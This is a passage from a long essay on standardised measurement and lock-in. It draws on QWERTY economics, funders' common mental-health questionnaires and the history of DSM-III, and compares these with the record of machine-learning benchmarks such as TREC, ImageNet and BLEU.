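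Heavy use can expose a test's flaws as well as hide them, as it did when users' reports led to corrections in Terminal-Bench. A wrong answer key or an impossible task leaves traces in the test's own output, so more users means more chances to notice it. But a flaw in what the test measures usually shows up only when its results are compared with a different measure. METR had to ask software maintainers to learn that they would reject many fixes that passed the automated tests, because rerunning those tests would not have revealed it. Finding this kind of flaw therefore depends on whether someone still funds other kinds of measurement.

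A laboratory that changes its evaluation method can no longer easily compare its new results with its own old ones or with those of anyone who hasn't changed. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s and call it lock-in. It applies to AI too, although the claim that changing methods is expensive looks weakest there, because most evaluations are software and a new version can reach every user in a day.

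### Why nobody wants to move first

In his 1985 paper *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David used the typewriter keyboard to explain lock-in. Typists learned the QWERTY layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout. In David's account, the market kept QWERTY because retraining was expensive, even after August Dvorak patented a better layout in the 1930s. David cited wartime US Navy experiments in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

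In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence for Dvorak's layout. They noted that Dvorak had probably taken part in the Navy's work, and that in a 1956 study for the US government, typists retrained on his layout made less progress than typists given extra practice on QWERTY. They argued that the survival of an old standard does not show that a market has failed. To show lock-in, someone has to name a better alternative that people knew about and that would have been worth switching to. By that test, a poor main benchmark is not enough to show that a field is locked in.

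Laboratories can stay with a worse method because none of them gains by switching alone. Suppose ten laboratories use an evaluation method that is worth 10 units to each of them, and a new method is worth 14. Each laboratory also gains 1 unit for every other laboratory that uses the same method, because it can compare results with them. If all ten keep the old method, each gets 10 + 9 = 19. If all ten switch, each gets 14 + 9 = 23, but a laboratory that switches alone gets only 14, so none wants to go first.

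| Other laboratories already using the new method | Value of staying | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 1 | 18 | 15 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 17 |
| 9 | 10 | 23 |

If each laboratory considers only who has already moved, the first three to move lose 5, 3 and 1 units. Once those three have moved, every other laboratory does better by following. A funder could therefore start the full move by compensating the first three with slightly more than 9 units in total. The full move is worth 40 units to the ten laboratories together.

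In their 1985 paper *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed that this kind of trap depends on uncertainty. If the laboratories decide in turn, and each knows that the others value the new method as it does, the first switches because it can work out that the rest will follow, and they do. If laboratories are unsure of one another, they may not switch. Suppose the first laboratory puts the chance that everyone follows at p, and that otherwise it ends up alone. Switching is then worth 23p + 14(1 − p), or 14 + 9p, which exceeds the 19 from staying with the old method only if p is more than 5/9, about 56%. Ten laboratories that all prefer the new method, but each put the chance at 50%, could wait for one another indefinitely.

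A standards body can solve this by asking all ten what they want and setting a date. In a later model, from 1988, Farrell and Saloner found that a committee coordinates more reliably than firms acting separately, but more slowly. The organisation that fixed a method may therefore be best able to replace it.

A group will find it harder to switch methods if its members want different things. A developer whose model leads the old benchmark, for example, has a reason to defend that benchmark. In the 1985 model, discussion removed the inertia when all the firms favoured the change, but could make it worse when their interests differed.

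The committee also has to know that the new method is worth 14. Suppose it is worth only 8 today and would reach 14 after five years of development. A well-run committee would compare 8 + 9 = 17 with 19 and reasonably keep the old method. But if the old method's official status has drawn funding away from those five years of work, the better method never appears. Under Liebowitz and Margolis's test, this would not count as lock-in, because nobody could name a superior alternative. This version of the critics' argument is the most worrying and the hardest to prove.

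A laboratory can avoid the choice by running both methods. It then gains the new method's 14 units and keeps the old method's 9 units of comparability, so running both is worthwhile as long as the added burden of the second method is less than 4 units. Mental-health researchers have debated a nearly identical arrangement.

### Four questionnaires for depression and anxiety

No blood test or scan measures depression reliably, so researchers depend on what people report in questionnaires. *Editorial Perspective* (Patalay and Fried, 2020) cites one count of over 280 depression scales developed in a century, and a review that found 19 different outcome measures in 30 trials. Scales for the same condition also ask about different symptoms. *The challenge of ensuring affordability, sustainability, consistency, and adaptability* (Krause, Chung and colleagues, 2021) cites a comparison of 126 mental-health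 questionnaires in which the average overlap in symptoms between such scales ranged from 29% for bipolar disorder to 58% for obsessive-compulsive disorder. When two trials of a treatment disagree, readers often can't tell whether the disagreement comes from the patients or the questionnaires.

In July 2020 two of the largest funders in the field, the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, announced a common set of measures:

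- the PHQ-9, nine questions about depression in adults;
- the GAD-7, seven questions about anxiety in adults;
- the RCADS, a questionnaire on depression and anxiety in children and adolescents;
- the WHODAS, a World Health Organization questionnaire on how far health problems limit an adult's daily life.

The detailed rules are looser than Patalay and Fried's description of this as a mandate that made funding for depression and anxiety research conditional on using the four measures. NIMH (2020) called the measures "expected" and told applicants who did not plan to use them to explain why. It exempted several types of award, including fellowships and small grants. Wellcome's *Common metrics in mental health research* requires one or more of the four, whichever fit the research question. Researchers may add any number of other measures, need not make the required ones their main outcome, and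 can ask for an exception if they justify it. An AI equivalent would be a rule that every developer seeking government money must report one of four named benchmarks alongside any others it runs.

### Four objections to the common measures

Patalay and Fried saw obvious benefits in standardizing, and their objections concern what happens when the chosen measures are imperfect.

The first objection is that the measures may not transfer to other uses and settings. The PHQ-9, a short screening questionnaire, was not designed to track how patients change during treatment. It asks about the past two weeks, so it is unsuitable for studying mood from hour to hour or estimating how many people ever become depressed. The funders also chose measures that had rarely been used in some of the settings they cared about. Of more than 30 population studies in the UK, two used the PHQ-9, two used the GAD-7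 and none used the other two measures. Wellcome had committed £200 million to depression and anxiety research in young people, yet a review of 81 school-based studies found none that used the RCADS and one that used the PHQ-9 and GAD-7. AI evaluators run the same risk when they take a benchmark designed to rank models and use it to decide whether a particular model is safe to release.

The measures could also narrow what researchers look for. Common depression scales cover more than 50 symptoms between them, and the PHQ-9 covers nine. Those nine nearly match the list in the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook. Anxiety and anger are common in depressed patients and are associated with worse outcomes, but neither is on the list. If large studies measure only the nine, they can't show whether a missing symptom matters more.

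Their objection about robustness applies most directly to AI. If two similar trials of a new treatment use different scales and reach opposite conclusions, the result is frustrating, and a common scale would prevent it. But if both trials use the same scale and find that the treatment works, their agreement may depend entirely on the scale, because it happens to cover the symptoms that improve or leaves out the ones that get worse.

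The PHQ-9 scores each symptom from 0 to 3. Suppose a drug improves sleep, tiredness and appetite by one point each but makes patients more irritable, which the PHQ-9 doesn't measure. The total falls by 3 points. Ten trials using the PHQ-9 would all show this improvement, and readers would consider the evidence unusually solid. If half the trials had used a scale that includes irritability, the results would have conflicted and somebody would have looked into it. In the error model used earlier for AI tests, the missed irritability belongs to the part of the error that repeating one method cannot reduce. Disagreement between measures is inconvenient, but it carries information that is lost when every trial uses the same measure.

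Finally, Patalay and Fried expected a two-tier science, in which funders might favour studies that already used the official measures over better studies that didn't. Researchers running a survey over decades might change questionnaires partway through to qualify for funding, and so break the continuity of their data. Even if NIMH and Wellcome applied their rules flexibly, other funders, journals and health services might adopt the same list and apply it rigidly.

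They noted that researchers cannot always add a second scale. A population survey may have room for only a few questions, so the required scale may replace a more suitable one. In the example of the ten laboratories, this is the case where running both methods costs too much. They asked the funders to approve a wider set of measures, test the scales across settings before requiring them, state the scales' limitations clearly, and build "speed bumps" into the introduction so that the effects could be checked before everyone had adopted the scales.

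### The case for "good enough"

The article by Krause and colleagues defends common measures. All five had worked on at least one of the initiatives that created them, and Miranda Wolpert was Wellcome's director of mental health. They know the practical problems well, but they also had a stake in the project's success.

Krause and colleagues concede that every existing measure is flawed. The initiatives often chose scales that were "good enough" so that they could get started and learn how to harmonise measurement at all. Researchers should treat the common measures as a minimum and add others. Krause and colleagues cite Patalay and Fried to support the idea that the additional scales can reveal problems in the common ones. For periodic review, they point to the International Consortium for Health Outcomes Measurement, whose steering groups look at evidence from pilot studies and consider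 whether to change the outcome measures it recommends.

They also see that review alone won't solve the problem, because changing a fixed questionnaire can make new data hard to compare with old. In the longer term, they propose moving to item banks, large pools of questions calibrated on one scale, so that different selections of questions still give comparable scores. They would also like an online hub where people share and adapt questionnaires as programmers share code, with a record of every version. They admit that the hub would probably put more versions into circulation and could make results harder to compare.

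Supporters of the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 as common measures also point to cost. Anyone can use, translate or modify these questionnaires without paying or asking permission, whereas a starter kit for one commercial set of youth questionnaires, with 25 booklets, cost $360.10 in 2021. If the common measures are free, researchers in poorer countries can afford to take part, which should broaden the evidence.

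Krause and colleagues also describe a case in which free choice among measures did not lead to close scrutiny of the most popular one. The revised Children's Depression Rating Scale is the most widely used symptom measure in trials of treatments for adolescent depression, although it is not one of the funders' four and the field has hundreds of alternatives. A systematic review found only six relevant studies of how well the scale works in depressed adolescents. None of them checked whether its questions cover the right content or whether it measures the same thing in different groups.

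The article also suggests caution in diagnosing lock-in. An item bank called PROMIS offered free English and Spanish versions, but by 2021 it had not displaced fixed questionnaires in much of the research on young people's anxiety and depression. Researchers may have had sound reasons to keep the questionnaires, rather than simply being unwilling to adopt a better method first. PROMIS's developers had calibrated it for people with chronic illnesses, and its most efficient form needs a computer, which some clinics can't provide.

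### What had happened by 2026

The initiative grew as its critics predicted. In *Common measures in mental health*, Farber, Gage and colleagues (2023) announced that a consortium of funders and journals would identify measures that both "can require all researchers to collect", in addition to whatever else a study needs. Canada's federal health-research agency, CIHR, has its own pilot of the same measures, described in *Common Measures in Mental Health Research*.

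Mental health researchers have still not all adopted the four questionnaires, despite their official status. *Building the Field with Harmonized and Context-Sensitive Measurement in Mental Health* (Krause, Gosling and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers use more than 4,200 outcome measures in mental health, and that fewer than half of depression studies report outcomes that others can combine. These figures cover research in general, so a better test of the rule's effect would be to compare the share of NIMH and Wellcome projects that used the four measures before and after 2020.

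The funders have also kept paying for alternatives. NIMH says it supports research into new ways of collecting clinical data and encourages researchers to use new instruments along with the recommended ones. Wellcome commissioned a set of measures based on wearable sensors and similar devices, presented in DiMe's *Measuring what matters in common mental health disorders*. The same project's *Application guides* mention the limited sensitivity of the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 among the obstacles to good evidence. So a funder can require a method while paying for its possible replacement. This is probably the best available answer to the fear that a standard deprives alternatives of support, though it requires the funder to do both deliberately.

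The critics' case looks stronger on timing. Patalay and Fried wanted evidence that the four scales worked across settings before anyone required them. Wellcome is now paying for continuously updated reviews of that evidence, according to CRESS's *METHODS develops a living evidence synthesis platform*. The two-year project began in December 2025, more than five years after the announcement. One of its leaders, Karolin Krause, was lead author of the 2021 defence. The project had reported no findings by July 2026, when Krause and colleagues called the four measures a "pragmatic starting point". NIMH acknowledges that it needs to revisit its recommended measures periodically and says it is working with other funders on a process for doing so. The same four questionnaires were still recommended in 2026.

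### A flaw in the instructions

The most serious new evidence concerns the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. Respondents rate how often in the past two weeks they have "been bothered by" each problem, from "not at all" to "nearly every day". Someone on holiday who sleeps late every day and enjoys it should answer "not at all" to the question about sleeping too much, but will answer "nearly every day" if they overlook the word "bothered". The first answer scores 0 and the second 3, which is enough to move a person's total from 8 to 11, across the commonly used threshold of 10.

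In *Interpretation Issues With the Patient Health Questionnaire Instructions*, Panayiotou, Razum and colleagues (2025) put this case to 503 people from the general US population and to patients with medium to high depression, after both groups had filled in a slightly adapted eight-question version. The intended answer was given by 54.7% of the general sample and 15.5% of the 342 patients who responded. When asked how they had answered the questionnaire a few minutes earlier, only 21.3% of the general sample and 11.7% of the patients said they had based their answers mainly on how often the problems bothered them. Eiko Fried, one of the critics from 2020, was a co-author. The team says that others need to repeat the study with other versions and languages.

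In both samples, people who read the instructions in different ways had similar total scores on the scale. But among the patients, those who had answered by frequency alone scored somewhat lower on a second depression questionnaire than those who had considered both frequency and bother. Researchers using only the official scale would have missed this difference.

Statistical checks can miss such flaws too. Barbic (2025), in *Calculating the Risks of “Prescriptive Measurement” versus “Meaningful Measurement” in integrated care*, examined the K10, a distress scale that many youth services use because experts recommend it. In data from 7,360 young people at nine Canadian centres, the scale was "reliable and valid" by the usual statistical standards. But its developers had picked the questions statistically and had never defined the concept they were meant to measure, so Barbic concludes that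 the K10 measures something, but it is unclear exactly what.

It is hard to say how much of the PHQ's trouble comes from its official status. The PHQ-9 dates from 2001 and was popular long before the funders acted. Mittan (2025) reports in *Confused by the doctor's questionnaire?* that Zachary Cohen, who led the study, began to suspect a problem 14 years earlier, during clinical training, when nearly every patient asked for help with the questions. That delay counts against the idea that heavy use exposes flaws quickly, but because most of it came before 2020, it is weak evidence that a mandate made things worse. The questionnaire's prominence also gave the team a reason to study it.

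Cohen suggests rewording the instructions to make clear whether they concern frequency or distress, but new wording would change the scores. The medical information service epocrates summarises a randomized trial of 200 US adults with depression or anxiety in which interviewers stressed the word "bothered" before a second round of the PHQ-9 and GAD-7. Scores fell substantially compared with standard administration. A reworded questionnaire might therefore need new thresholds, and a patient whose score fell from 12 to 9 between the two versions might not have improved at all. The hard part of rewording the questionnaire would be working out what twenty years of earlier scores mean on the new scale.

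Other institutions have built on the PHQ-9 in the meantime. The psychiatrist Thomas Insel, a former director of NIMH, writes in *Measures That Matter* that a set of US health care quality standards requires it, and that researchers trying to detect depression from phone data treat it as "ground truth". He also cites a study in which PHQ-9 scores were only loosely related to people's daily mood ratings over the same two weeks, and depended mostly on the peak and most recent ratings.

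Judging new methods by how well they agree with an old one creates a form of lock-in that the ten-laboratory example leaves out. Suppose the old depression scale correlates 0.7 with how depressed people actually are. A perfect new measure would then correlate 0.7 with the old scale, while a close copy that repeated the old scale's errors might correlate 0.9. Anyone who judged the two by their agreement with the old scale would choose the copy. AI researchers could make the same mistake if they accepted a new benchmark only when it ranked models in the same order as an established one.

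### When working definitions become real things

The nine symptoms in the PHQ-9 go back to an earlier standard, the third edition of the DSM (DSM-III), published in 1980. Around 1970, comparisons between New York and London had found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia in similar patients far more often than British psychiatrists did. In response, DSM-III set out explicit criteria for each disorder. Its main purpose was reliability, meaning that two psychiatrists who saw the same patient would reach the same diagnosis.

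Two doctors can agree on a diagnosis even if it doesn't correspond to a single illness. Under the later version of the criteria, doctors diagnose major depression when a patient has at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. This allows 227 combinations of symptoms, and two patients with the same diagnosis may have only one symptom in common.

In a 2010 article, *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders: The Problem of Reification*, Steven Hyman, who directed NIMH from 1996 to 2001, described how psychiatrists came to treat the DSM criteria as descriptions of real, separate diseases, though the criteria had begun as working conventions. Grant reviewers, journals and drug regulators organised their work around the categories. Researchers looking for genes or brain mechanisms chose their patients by DSM diagnosis, which made it hard to find anything that cut across diagnoses.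 A bad metre bar would not have caused this confusion, because the people who used it did not think it explained what length was.

DSM-III's defenders can reasonably reply that before 1980, studies of "depression" in two hospitals might have covered quite different patients. Shared criteria let researchers discover that many patients qualify for several disorders at once, which is a strong reason to doubt that the disorders are separate. Too much variety can also slow correction. *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* points out that researchers use questionnaire data to revise the DSM, and asks what happens if the questionnaires measure different things under the same name. The DSM-III criteria probably helped researchers find the criteria's faults sooner, but then made it harder to move quickly to anything better.

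The teams in the third international joint exercise wanted similar rules for AI agents, such as one on whether sending a doctor a patient's named details counts as a leak. Such a rule would let laboratories agree on how many leaks an agent causes. If regulators and developers then used that count for ten years to judge whether an agent is "safe with private data", they would repeat the history of DSM-III.

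NIMH tried to lead psychiatry away from the DSM. Around 2009 it began to develop an alternative framework for research, and in 2013 Insel, its director, announced that the institute would shift its research away from DSM categories. Funders can coordinate such a move, as the economic models suggest. Yet in 2020 NIMH expected applicants to use measures that included the PHQ-9 and an assessment taken from the DSM's fifth edition. Patalay and Fried warned at the time that this risked undoing years of progress.

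## What shared benchmarks did for machine-learning research

Machine-learning researchers have competed on common tests since the late 1980s, while mental-health funders agreed on their four questionnaires only in 2020, so machine learning gives both sides of the argument a much longer record to explain. That record mixes success in engineering with success in the science of evaluation. Engineers use a benchmark to find out which of two systems works better, and so to build better ones. People who study evaluation want to know what the score measures, and a benchmark can help engineers a great deal even if nobody ever finds that out.

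### The common task method

DARPA, the US defence research agency, paid for much of the early work on AI but had no dependable way to judge it. Some managers judged projects by the speakers' "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness", according to a DARPA-commissioned history recounted in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024). By the mid-1980s, expensive projects had failed to deliver what they promised and funding was short.

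In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest in which researchers would write programs to transcribe previously unseen recordings. The most accurate program would win the grant, and every contestant would have to share their methods. Charles Wayne organised the first round in 1987, between a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University and a statistical model from the company BBN. The statistical model won narrowly that year and easily the next, when five more teams took part.

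Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". Years of debate had not settled the matter, but the contest did. Everyone knew its measure was crude, because counting correct words ignores which words matter to the meaning of a sentence. One speech researcher complained that the change was like being back in first grade.

The approach became known as the common task method, or common task framework. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four components of the modern version:

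- a problem, such as naming the digit in a small image of handwriting;
- a dataset, divided into a training part for building systems and a test part for judging them;
- a metric, such as the share of digits a system names correctly;
- a public ranking.

Organisers keep the test part out of training because a program could otherwise memorise the answers. If the test items are a random sample and have had no influence on the system, the test score is a good estimate of how the system would do on new items from the same source. A standard result in statistics gives the margin. With n test items and k systems, there is at least a 95% chance that every system's score is within

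√(ln(40k) / 2n)

of its true accuracy. For one system and 10,000 items, this is 1.4 percentage points. For 1,000 systems, it is still only 2.3 points, so a whole field can share one test set at little cost in precision.

The formula assumes that developers built all 1,000 systems before seeing any scores. If they adjust their systems after each result, the systems are no longer independent of the test, and Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the margins can become much wider. This problem affects test sets that anyone can download, but a contest can avoid it by using new recordings every year.

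### What TREC was worth

NIST applied the method to search. In 1990 and 1991 DARPA asked Donna Harman, a NIST researcher, to help build a large document collection for one of its programmes. Harman suggested releasing it to everyone and holding a workshop to compare results. That workshop, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), first met in 1992. Each TREC test collection has documents, queries, and human judgements of which documents are relevant to each query. The first held about 750,000 documents, while the largest collection in common use before it had held about 12,000.

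Few benchmarks have had their value estimated in money. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST’s Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, estimated TREC's value from 1991 to 2009 by comparison with a hypothetical history in which no public agency had supported it. They did the work under a contract with NIST. They interviewed experts and surveyed search researchers, asking how much TREC's resources were worth to them. They received 404 responses and based the estimates on the 93 from the United States. Of these, 28 came from companies that accounted for 58% of American firms' research spending on search.

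| | Respondents' organisations only | Scaled up to the whole US field |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $105 million | $153 million |
| Costs to TREC's funders and users | $30 million | $30 million |
| Benefits, discounted at 7% a year | $53.3 million | $80.7 million |
| Costs, discounted at 7% a year | $15.9 million | $15.9 million |
| Discounted benefit per dollar of cost | $3.35 | $5.07 |

These figures leave out people who use search engines. Respondents attributed about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009 to TREC, and Rowe and colleagues estimated from this that TREC had saved American users up to 3.15 billion hours. Both the attribution and the conversion to hours are guesses, and Rowe and colleagues sensibly left the hours out of the ratio.

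The ratio depends on what researchers said about a programme they used. Of the 93 American respondents, 91 had worked with TREC's test collections, and people who had no use for TREC had little reason to answer. Even if respondents overstated its value threefold, though, the lower estimate would still be just above one dollar of benefit per dollar spent. It is harder to check what would have happened without TREC. Another group might have built a large collection a few years later, although Rowe and colleagues say nobody else was working on the problem at the time.

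Rowe and colleagues also cite some evidence of technical progress on a fixed test, a 1997 analysis that ran each year's systems on the original 1992 collection. Most systems had improved significantly, and the analysts' own had improved by an average of 20% to 25% a year.

People often used TREC's parts separately, which may be the most useful finding for anyone designing a standard. In the survey, 71% of respondents had applied its evaluation methods to document collections from elsewhere, and 47% had used its collections for tasks that TREC never studied. The methods spread further than any particular task set and stayed useful longer. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving search research but told the team that its influence on web search had weakened from the early 2000s, because its collections had not kept up with the size of those that search companies were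 using.

TREC also produced research on measurement itself. Two people often disagree about whether a document is relevant, so in the late 1990s Ellen Voorhees of NIST tested how much the scores depended on who did the judging. She had different assessors judge the same documents. Two assessors' lists of relevant documents typically overlapped by less than half, and the systems' absolute scores changed with the assessor, but their ranking hardly changed. Researchers could therefore rely on TREC scores to compare systems, but not to estimate what share of the relevant documents a real user would find.

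### How ImageNet changed researchers' minds

Around 2010, most machine-learning researchers thought neural networks were unpromising. They were slow and awkward to train, and other statistical methods had better mathematical guarantees. From 2010 to 2017, an annual contest tested how well programs could recognise objects in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 26% for the next-best team. An answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses.

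Koch and Peterson describe AlexNet as nearly identical in structure to a network from 1989, but with eight hidden layers instead of three and 60 million adjustable numbers instead of 10,000. Its builders could train a network that large because they had graphics cards to run it on and 1.3 million labelled images from ImageNet.

The result persuaded people quickly. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three leading figures in the field, later named it the catalyst of the deep-learning revolution, and counts 2013 as the revolution's first year. The researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson, interviewed by Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues (2023) for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, thinks that ImageNet overcame a stigma and that deep learning might otherwise have been delayed by many more years. Nobody can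 verify this. Neural networks were doing well on other image and language tests at about the same time, and graphics cards were getting cheaper regardless of the contest, so ImageNet probably sped up a change that was coming anyway.

This episode is a challenge for critics of standards, because a fixed test helped an unpopular method defeat the established ones. This was possible because the organisers set the task but let contestants use any method. Sceptics could see that a 15% error rate was better than 26% without accepting any theory of neural networks. The same freedom has helped outside computer science. Freiesleben and Zezulka point to the 2024 Nobel Prize awarded to John Jumper and Demis Hassabis, whose protein-structure models far outperformed earlier methods in CASP, a contest that began in 1994.

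It is less clear what the contest proved about image recognition in general. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish three conclusions that people draw from an ImageNet score. The first is that the model would do equally well on new images from the same source, which follows from the statistics of a withheld test set. The second is that it would do well on other collections of images. The third and most ambitious is that the field is getting better at image classification in general, which depends on what people mean by "image classification" and on whether ImageNet's categories represent it. The second and third conclusions need evidence from outside the benchmark.

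### A hidden test for 2026

NIST still runs contests of this kind. In July 2026 it announced a testing programme called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). An organisation offers a task and data that nobody else can see, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests on its own systems. In its road map, NIST (2026) promises a public ranking with the metric, score and uncertainty for each model. AITE began with three tests and results from a single model. The initial tests involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST hopes to expand the programme in four phases to hundreds of tasks.

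AITE resembles Sears's approach in using unseen data, a common metric and a neutral organiser. But it offers no grant to the winner, and developers train on whatever they like instead of on a common dataset. Outside organisations choose the tasks, which could give AITE more variety than a contest with one official problem. In the early phases, NIST will select among these organisations partly by how easy their tests are to add. That is understandable for a new programme, but the questions in many weak benchmarks were also chosen for convenience. Taking part is voluntary, and it is too early to say whether AITE's scores predict anything about how models perform in use.

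### BLEU

Translation researchers had a harder time with their common measure. BLEU, which IBM researchers published in 2002, scores a machine translation by comparing it with one written by a person. Let p₁ be the share of the machine's words that appear in the human version, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ the shares of its two-, three- and four-word sequences that do. The score is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

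where BP is a penalty for translations that are too short. Suppose the human version is "The minister said on Monday that she would not resign."

| Machine translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minister said on Monday that she would resign. | 9/9 | 7/8 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| On Monday the minister ruled out stepping down. | 4/8 | 2/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0.78 | 0 |

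BLEU gives 0.80 to the translation that reverses the meaning and 0 to the accurate one. It was intended for whole test sets, where errors like this partly average out. It helped engineers because they could check a change to their system in seconds instead of paying people to read the output. NIST used BLEU in its translation contests.

In 2006, Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Philipp Koehn showed that a higher BLEU score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), Marie, Fujita and Rubino reviewed the evaluations in 769 papers published between 2010 and 2020. Researchers had proposed at least 108 metrics that they claimed were better than BLEU, yet a growing number of papers drew their conclusions only from differences in BLEU, with neither human evaluation nor a test of statistical significance.

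Lock-in explains part of this. A better metric was easy to download, but a researcher who dropped BLEU lost the comparison with every earlier paper. Marie and colleagues found, however, that many of these comparisons were poor anyway. Authors increasingly copied scores from older papers without confirming that the data were the same or that the scores were comparable. Matt Post had shown in 2018 that common ways of preparing the text before scoring could change BLEU by as much as 1.8 points, more than many published improvements, and had released a tool that standardized those choices. Translation researchers had therefore kept a weak metric for the sake of comparability but got little of it. A procedural standard in 2002 would have prevented that problem, though it might also have made BLEU harder to abandon.

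### A contest for the metrics

BLEU's defenders in this argument are defending common tasks, and they can point out that a common task finally weakened BLEU. From 2008, the annual machine-translation conference, WMT, ran a shared task to evaluate metrics. Organisers gave every metric the same translations and compared its scores with human ratings. BLEU repeatedly did worse than its rivals.

The contest's own methods also needed correcting. In 2020 Nitika Mathur, Timothy Baldwin and Trevor Cohn showed that one or two unusually bad translation systems could make a metric appear to agree with human ratings far better than it did, because almost any metric gives a terrible system a low score. Other researchers found that professional translators, marking specific errors, ranked systems differently from the paid non-experts whose ratings the organisers had been using. The organisers changed the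 contest's human ratings accordingly. Their 2022 report included their conclusion, "Stop Using BLEU", in its title.

Translation researchers now generally rely on metrics such as COMET and MetricX, which are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations. They also use language models as judges, and have experts mark errors when the result matters. Many papers still report BLEU as well. Although no one had to manufacture or ship anything, this change took more than 15 years from the 2006 criticism, about as long as the correction of the ohm.

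Some of the delay was reasonable. Most of the 108 rivals offered modest improvements, and a researcher in 2012 could not easily tell which would last. The neural metrics that won convincingly date from around 2020. Liebowitz and Margolis's test for lock-in requires a known alternative worth switching to, so the clearest period of lock-in is shorter than 15 years. But because the field judged papers by BLEU, researchers had little reason to invent a replacement, and the metrics contest was one of the few places where they got credit for doing so.

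### A few datasets from a few institutions

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how concentrated dataset use had become across machine learning. Their data came from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of papers and the datasets they use, and covered 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition and sentiment analysis.

Koch and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if a research community uses all its datasets equally often and 1 if it uses only one of them. After they adjusted for the size and age of each community, the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, and the median in 2020 was 0.60. In a community that used five datasets 100 times in all, a change in the counts from 50, 20, 14, 10 and 6 to 60, 15, 15, 5 and 5 would produce about the same rise,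 from 0.49 to 0.60.

Datasets from just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all the uses traced. Researchers also relied heavily on datasets made for other tasks, which accounted for at least 71.9% of use in more than half of the computer-vision communities. Only 7.49% of the papers on generating images tested their systems on a dataset made for that purpose. Readers could not have learned from the ranking tables that a dataset built to measure one construct was being used to measure another.

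Language research communities, by contrast, created more of their own datasets and borrowed fewer. Their trend towards concentration was weaker and may have been absent, since the estimate depended on the details of the statistical model. Koch and colleagues could not explain these differences, but text may be easier to collect and label than images.

They also give reasons not to treat all concentration as harmful. A community has to study a benchmark closely to learn whether it is any good, and most laboratories cannot obtain some kinds of data, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars. Their counts of dataset use do not show that a less concentrated field would have learned more.

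### Progress and narrowing together

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking both sped up AI research and narrowed it to a "monoculture" of ever-larger neural networks. They interviewed 45 people from government, universities and industry, and tracked five families of methods through 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018. From 2013, papers on deep learning multiplied. The number of papers on other methods stayed about level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

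Their explanation starts with researchers' incentives. If a paper needs a record score to be published, the safest plan is to take the current best system and improve it slightly. An unfamiliar approach may need years of work before it can compete, and that work goes unrewarded in the meantime. Evaluation also became narrower. Early machine-learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that learned from little data got credit for it. Tables showing only the final accuracy largely replaced these graphs. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a closely related preprint, adds that deep learning reinforced the habit, because large networks are so hard to interpret that there was little else to judge them by.

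Benchmarks alone did not produce a monoculture. Researchers competed on them for about 25 years before 2012, while several families of methods flourished side by side. Koch and Peterson explain that peer reviewers and theorists still cared about simplicity and efficiency, and that computers were too weak for any one family to pull far ahead. The monoculture also required cheap computing, huge datasets and large companies that could pay for both.

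A simpler reply is that researchers moved to deep learning because it worked. Dropping inferior methods narrows a field without necessarily harming it. Koch and Peterson argue that some of the other methods had advantages that a ranking by accuracy did not measure, such as needing less data or being easier to explain. They do not claim that the other methods would have been more accurate, and they think it is impossible to answer whether a monoculture is better or worse for knowledge. But their evidence does show that a shared metric can redirect a whole field, which is a good reason to choose the metric carefully.

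### Rankings that survive bad scores

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He notes that statisticians advise locking a test set away, but machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet and tuned their systems to them for years, which should have made the results worthless.

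Model rankings can hold up on new data even when scores do not. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy, so the published scores were a poor guide to performance on even slightly different images, but the models kept nearly the same order. Hardt and Olawale Salaudeen later built ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately different in other respects. When they trained and tested well-known model designs from the ImageNet years on it, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

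In the error model used earlier for test methods, the shared shift b is large in these cases and the model-specific effect g is small. Recht's new images shifted every model's score by roughly 12 points but changed the gaps between models by only a point or two.

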